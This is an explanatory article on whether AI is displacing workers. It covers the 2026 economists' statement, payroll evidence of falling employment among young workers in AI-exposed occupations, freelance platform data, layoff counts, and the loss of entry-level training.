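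On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did, and that this could cause large-scale job losses but also greatly raise living standards. Executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

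The MIT Stone Center's statement *We Must Act Now* (2026) asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of powerful AI and to create incentives, safeguards and institutions that would steer it towards supporting people and serving society. It doesn't endorse a basic income, a public fund or a shorter working week. Korinek told Fortune that "we are driving in the fog", and Lichtenberg (2026) takes the statement as an admission that economists don't know what will happen.

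Such general wording made it easy for people who disagree about policy to sign, but it leaves governments without a first step. Steering is difficult because the same model that helps an accountant draft returns can replace her once it no longer needs checking, and a company that holds back from automating may lose customers to one that doesn't. Korinek and Juelfs support steering for as long as most people depend on wages, though they accept that it sacrifices some output. Once labour is worth too little to live on, they would have people rely on other income.

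The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* disputes the emphasis on technology, blaming slow wage growth on policies that weakened workers against their employers. It argues that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position. That could help workers win higher pay or shorter hours while employers still need them. It would do little for people whose employers could replace them all with machines, unless they had already won a share of the income from those machines.

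## Checking the predictions against employment data

If AI is already taking over paid work, employment records should show it, but people disagree about what to look for. The Carnegie Endowment divides the debate into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace workers quickly. The patient expect technical flaws and the difficulty of reorganising companies to slow adoption. The excited expect higher productivity to create demand for more workers. Each camp predicts a different outcome for jobs exposed to AI, meaning jobs with many tasks that AI could do or speed up.

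| Data series | AI replaces workers | Firms adopt AI slowly | AI raises demand for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment in exposed jobs | Falls behind other jobs, perhaps among the young first | Follows the rest of the economy | Grows at least as fast as in other jobs |
| Wages in exposed jobs | Fall behind | Follow other wages | Rise faster than other wages |
| Hours in exposed jobs | Fall | Little change | Hold steady or rise |
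| Vacancies in exposed jobs | Fall | Little change | Rise |
| Productivity | Grows faster | Grows at the old pace | Grows faster |
| Labour share | Falls | Continues its old trend | Could go either way |

Faster productivity growth would be evidence against slow adoption. Wages and employment in jobs exposed to AI would then help show whether it was replacing workers or making them more valuable. All three camps could also be right at once, each about different workers.

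### How many firms and workers use AI

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's December 2026 article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's November 2026 article *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* reports that 53 per cent of employees surveyed in the third quarter used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

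The Census figure is lower partly because it counts a two-person shop and a large bank as one business each. Employees may also use AI that their employer hasn't officially adopted. Neither figure measures how much work the AI does.

AI use is generally rising, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) notes that some recent workplace surveys show a decline. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent.

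A rough calculation shows why the effects could be hard to see. Suppose the 16 per cent of employees who use AI daily save a tenth of their working time, and the 37 per cent who use it less often save a hundredth. Together they save about 2 per cent of all working hours. That is about half a per cent a year over the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in productivity growth. Even with these savings, profits might not rise, because competition can force firms to pass the savings on to customers.

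Firms' use of AI can stay modest even though the models do well on tests of professional work. Economic Innovation Group (2026) points out that replacing staff takes much more than access to a chatbot. A firm has to connect the AI to its own software, get security guarantees and redesign how its people work. An accountancy firm that does all this for tax returns has to do much of it again for payroll.

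Even widespread use of AI may not reduce employment. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He was largely right about the technology, but not about jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator, yet radiologists are in short supply. An ageing population needs more scans, and radiologists also check findings against a patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report.

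### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence of harm to workers comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million Americans. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used them to report a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. They have since extended the data to June 2026.

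In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They rank occupations by exposure, using GPT-4's estimates of how susceptible each O*NET task was to automation by language models. They then divide the occupations into five groups and compare the two most exposed with the other three.

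Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the less exposed ones grew by about 10 per cent. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gives a shortfall of 15 per cent for July 2025. The 19 per cent should be compared with this figure, because the original 13 per cent came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm.

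Experienced workers show no such gap. In the exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers, not because more young workers left. Workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both the most and the least exposed occupations. Base pay hardly differed by exposure, but it leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the highly paid occupations where AI might have the largest effect.

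The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided conversations with Claude into those in which users delegated a task and those in which they worked on it with the AI. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where delegation was common. Where people mostly worked with the AI, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. This is consistent with AI replacing some workers and making others more productive.

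Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) don't see widespread job displacement across the economy. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* shows that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1 per cent higher in July than a year earlier, compared with a rise of 1.1 per cent in the least exposed.

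### A large fall in a small group

A 19 per cent shortfall may not be obvious in national figures because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of the sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and about 57 per cent of them were in the more exposed occupations. In a workforce of 100,000, that is about 4,220 people.

- If their number had grown by 10 per cent, there would have been about 4,640 of them by June 2026.
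- Their number fell by 11 per cent instead, to about 3,760.
- The shortfall is about 890 jobs, or 0.9 per cent of the original workforce.

In this example, total employment grows by 6 per cent, to 106,000, when it would otherwise have grown by 6.9 per cent. Over three and a half years, the difference is about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Some of the missing young workers will also have found jobs in other occupations, which would make the effect on total employment even smaller.

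If the whole American private sector, with about 135 million jobs, had followed the same pattern, the shortfall would have grown by roughly 28,000 jobs a month. That is large compared with the 38,000 private jobs that ADP (2026) estimates employers added in August. But the official monthly survey of employers has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, so nobody could detect the effect from the monthly total.

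Official employment figures for a sector also don't show which occupations lost jobs. The magazine The Argument explains that a loss of 57,000 jobs in the technology sector doesn't mean AI has displaced 57,000 software developers. The sector also employs recruiters and sales staff, and many developers work for banks or hospitals.

### Whether AI caused the gap

Interest rates are the most common rival explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and many technology firms had overhired during the pandemic. But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer occupations. It also barely changes when they adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and it kept widening after rates peaked. Their measure of sensitivity is imperfect because it comes from rate changes before 2020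 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods.

The pandemic's effect is clearer. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal can't explain the whole decline.

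Education is harder to rule out. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling, may have hurt young graduates. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the decline relative to the least exposed fifth shrinks from about 18 per cent to 9. In another version of the sample, it shrinks from 19 per cent to 6, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. But this adjustment could also remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

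The decline may also have started too early for AI to be the cause. The Economic Innovation Group finds it implausible that firms across the country could have redesigned their work and replaced junior staff within six months of ChatGPT's launch. It also seems unlikely that many managers had stopped hiring in anticipation of AI by then, though that would not have required redesigning any work. The objection is much weaker for the declines of 2025 and 2026, when firms had far better AI systems and more time to adapt.

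If AI is affecting jobs, firms that use it should change more than firms that don't. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested this in Denmark by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024 and linking the answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 AI-exposed occupations they studied, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users saved just under 3 per cent of their working time.

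According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Humlum and Vestergaard found in their 2026 update that Denmark has the same age pattern as the United States, but that changes in a firm's employment were unrelated to whether it encouraged staff to use AI. This is some of the best evidence against blaming AI for the pattern. It isn't conclusive, because staff may use AI without encouragement, and the surveys took place before AI agents could complete long tasks.

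By contrast, an American study by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment barely changed. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler also found a fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI, but in their data remote work explains it. Many of these jobs can be done at home, and young people may be harder to train remotely.

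Studies of the whole American economy mostly find little effect of AI on employment. The Budget Lab at Yale used the government's monthly household survey and found almost no relationship between exposure to AI and changes in total employment. A follow-up by Martha Gimbel and two co-authors, which allowed for other differences between occupations, found no evidence of a relationship. The survey reaches too few people to follow young workers in particular occupations reliably, so these results don't contradict the payroll study.

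In the larger American Community Survey, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind by about 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP sample. The survey result is small enough to be due to chance. The ADP sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the country, so 19 per cent is probably too high as a national figure.

Data on new graduates are similarly ambiguous. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. But FAI's *The Bottom Rung* notes that unemployment has risen in parallel among other young people, who are less likely to do desk work that AI can take over. A Brookings review calls the evidence on AI's current effects inconclusive and says it is premature to claim that particular groups have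 been harmed.

It is fair to call it "premature" to claim that AI has caused a job loss of a particular size. But the payroll data show a growing gap in the occupations where people delegate most to AI, and interest rates and technology firms don't explain it. It would be surprising if AI had contributed nothing to it.

### Freelance work

Freelance markets may react sooner than payrolls, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the project. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites the data firm Vollna's count of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. The number of projects fell in 11 of 12 main categories, with writing down 32 per cent and translation down 20 per cent. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3 per cent and the market as a whole by 19.1 per cent.

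Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting demand for contracts worth $500 or less. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90 per cent in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13 per cent. Total income from this work therefore rose by about 65 per cent, but a freelancer with the same number of contracts earned less.

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a more cheerful study. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* emphasises new combinations of skills and larger budgets for AI-related projects. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money from freelance contracts, so both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates freelance work. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main numbers, which compare AI-related work with other work of the same type posted in the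 same month:

- fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent larger;
- hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher;
- hourly contracts involved about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days.

The larger budgets therefore seem to pay mainly for more work. The study covers data up to April 2026 and doesn't establish that AI caused any of these differences. Its findings are compatible with Vollna's figures, since AI projects can be large while simple projects disappear.

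Experienced freelancers may also be losing their advantage. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers which suggests that clients now treat skilled and less skilled workers as more interchangeable. If so, AI could lower the pay for expertise without reducing employment. But these figures all come from one platform, and some clients may have moved to its competitors.

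### Layoffs and exposure scores

American employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). The figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people a month, or about 10 million in half a year, so the cuts attributed to AI are about 1 per cent of the total.

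The true number could be higher or lower. An executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell shareholders that AI has made the company more efficient. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The count also covers only announced layoffs, so it misses the main change in the payroll data, which is that firms are hiring fewer graduates.

Polls of employed people probably understate job losses from AI, because they leave out anyone who lost a job and hasn't found another. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed adults about the years 2023 to 2026. About 3 per cent had lost a job because of AI, 6 per cent had got a role that AI created, and 9 per cent had received a promotion linked to AI.

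Most of the employment studies rely on exposure scores, which estimate what AI could affect rather than what people use it for. The economist Jed Kolko told EconoFact (2026) that exposure can mean an activity is affected "for better or worse". A tax preparer and a tax lawyer might have the same score, even though AI replaces most of the preparer's work and helps the lawyer serve more clients. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) also warns against treating exposure as a forecast of displacement.

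Vacancy data can also be misleading. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs but with less intention of filling them. Advertised vacancies could then rise while hiring falls.

### Learning a profession when AI does the junior work

In a November 2026 essay on the White House Council of Economic Advisers, Jason Furman estimates that AI directed by senior economists could do 95 per cent of his first job there, as a junior staff member. The rest was travelling with his boss, which included fetching a new tie to replace a stained one. The chair's job is safer because it consists mostly of meetings, briefings, speeches and testimony to Congress.

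Furman argues that how safe a job is from AI depends on its tasks, not on the worker's talent or rank. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, spend their time running meetings and building coalitions, so they are probably safer than some senior economists at his old council. A single exposure score for "economist" would not reflect these differences in tasks.

The essay followed an outcry over Furman's remark to Axios that, given a choice between 20 staff economists and today's AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Irwin (2026) collected the objections in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*.

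Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said its work is highly customized and depends on "reading-the-room", which he thinks AI does badly. This is a good objection to replacing everyone, but Furman would keep about ten people for that kind of work. Casey Mulligan, the chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, challenged the arithmetic. After he built AI tools at two federal offices, those offices needed more economists because faster research led other officials to ask for more of it.

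Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, made the most troubling point, which is that Furman's junior staff went on to run economic policy at the Treasury, found the Yale Budget Lab and publish research. "No model does that," she wrote. Furman shares the concern. If offices stop hiring junior economists, they save money now, but some years later there will be fewer experienced economists to hire because fewer people will have gotten a first job.

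In *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, Harker (2026), who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for a decade, describes entry-level work as training with a hidden subsidy that AI has cut. Suppose a trainee at an accountancy firm costs $60,000 a year and prepares tax returns worth $50,000. Her work subsidizes her training, which costs the firm only $10,000. If AI can prepare the same returns for $2,000, her work saves the firm only $2,000, and training her costs $58,000.

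The firm might still pay if it could be sure of keeping her. But once she is trained, a rival that spent nothing on her training can offer her more. Each firm therefore has a reason to let others do the training, even though all of them will need experienced accountants.

How much this matters depends on whether people can learn another way. Bove (2026), in *A Nobel economist figured out 60 years ago that people learn best*, recalls Kenneth Arrow's finding that workers improve by doing their jobs, and reports the Atlanta Fed's concern that AI is taking that chance away from young workers. But much junior work is repetitive and teaches little after the first few months. A trainee who reviews tax returns prepared by an AI, or practises on invented clients, might learn faster than one who spends two years typing figures into forms, though she might also learn to approve work she couldn't have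 done herself.

AEI reports that in a model by the economist Enrique Ide, automating 30 per cent of entry-level tasks slows American growth by more than 0.3 percentage points a year. If the economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year instead of 2, output would be about a quarter lower after a century. AEI cautions that a century is a very long time to predict, and AI may change what expertise is worth well before then.

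Some employers are already acting on the worry. Fore reports in *MIT AI expert warns automating Gen Z entry-level jobs could backfire* that IBM and Salesforce are investing in young staff, while the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee warns other companies against cutting junior jobs. The danger is greatest if AI masters junior work and then improves slowly, because employers would still need experts but have too few. If AI could soon do the senior work too, employers would not lack expertise, but trainees would have no profession to enter.

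### Employment data and full automation

Stanford's payroll figures end in June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, and firms take months or years to reorganise around a new system. So the main employment studies describe the effects of weaker models at firms that were still learning to use them.

Economy-wide data don't yet suggest a rapid transformation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 signs of explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, it had found no evidence for seven, mild evidence for three and strong evidence for two. One of those two is the rising share of income that goes to capital, but this trend long predates generative AI, so it is weak evidence of AI's effect. Growth in total factor productivity, the output that extra labour and capital don't account for, shows no break from recent years.

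These figures are evidence against the claim that AI has already replaced much of the workforce, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it eventually could. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise while machines take over most tasks and collapse only when few tasks are left for people, so steady employment and growing pay now are compatible with full automation later. But the fall in junior hiring isn't evidence that full automation is coming, because AI might take over routine desk work and then improve very slowly at everything else.

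Future data could show whether AI is moving beyond junior work. If it is, experienced workers in exposed occupations should also start to see less hiring, followed by layoffs and lower pay. Computing and publishing firms would be a sensible place to look, since most of them already use AI. To study cleaners, nurses and builders, researchers would need records of what robots do at work, because scores based on language models contain almost no information about physical jobs.
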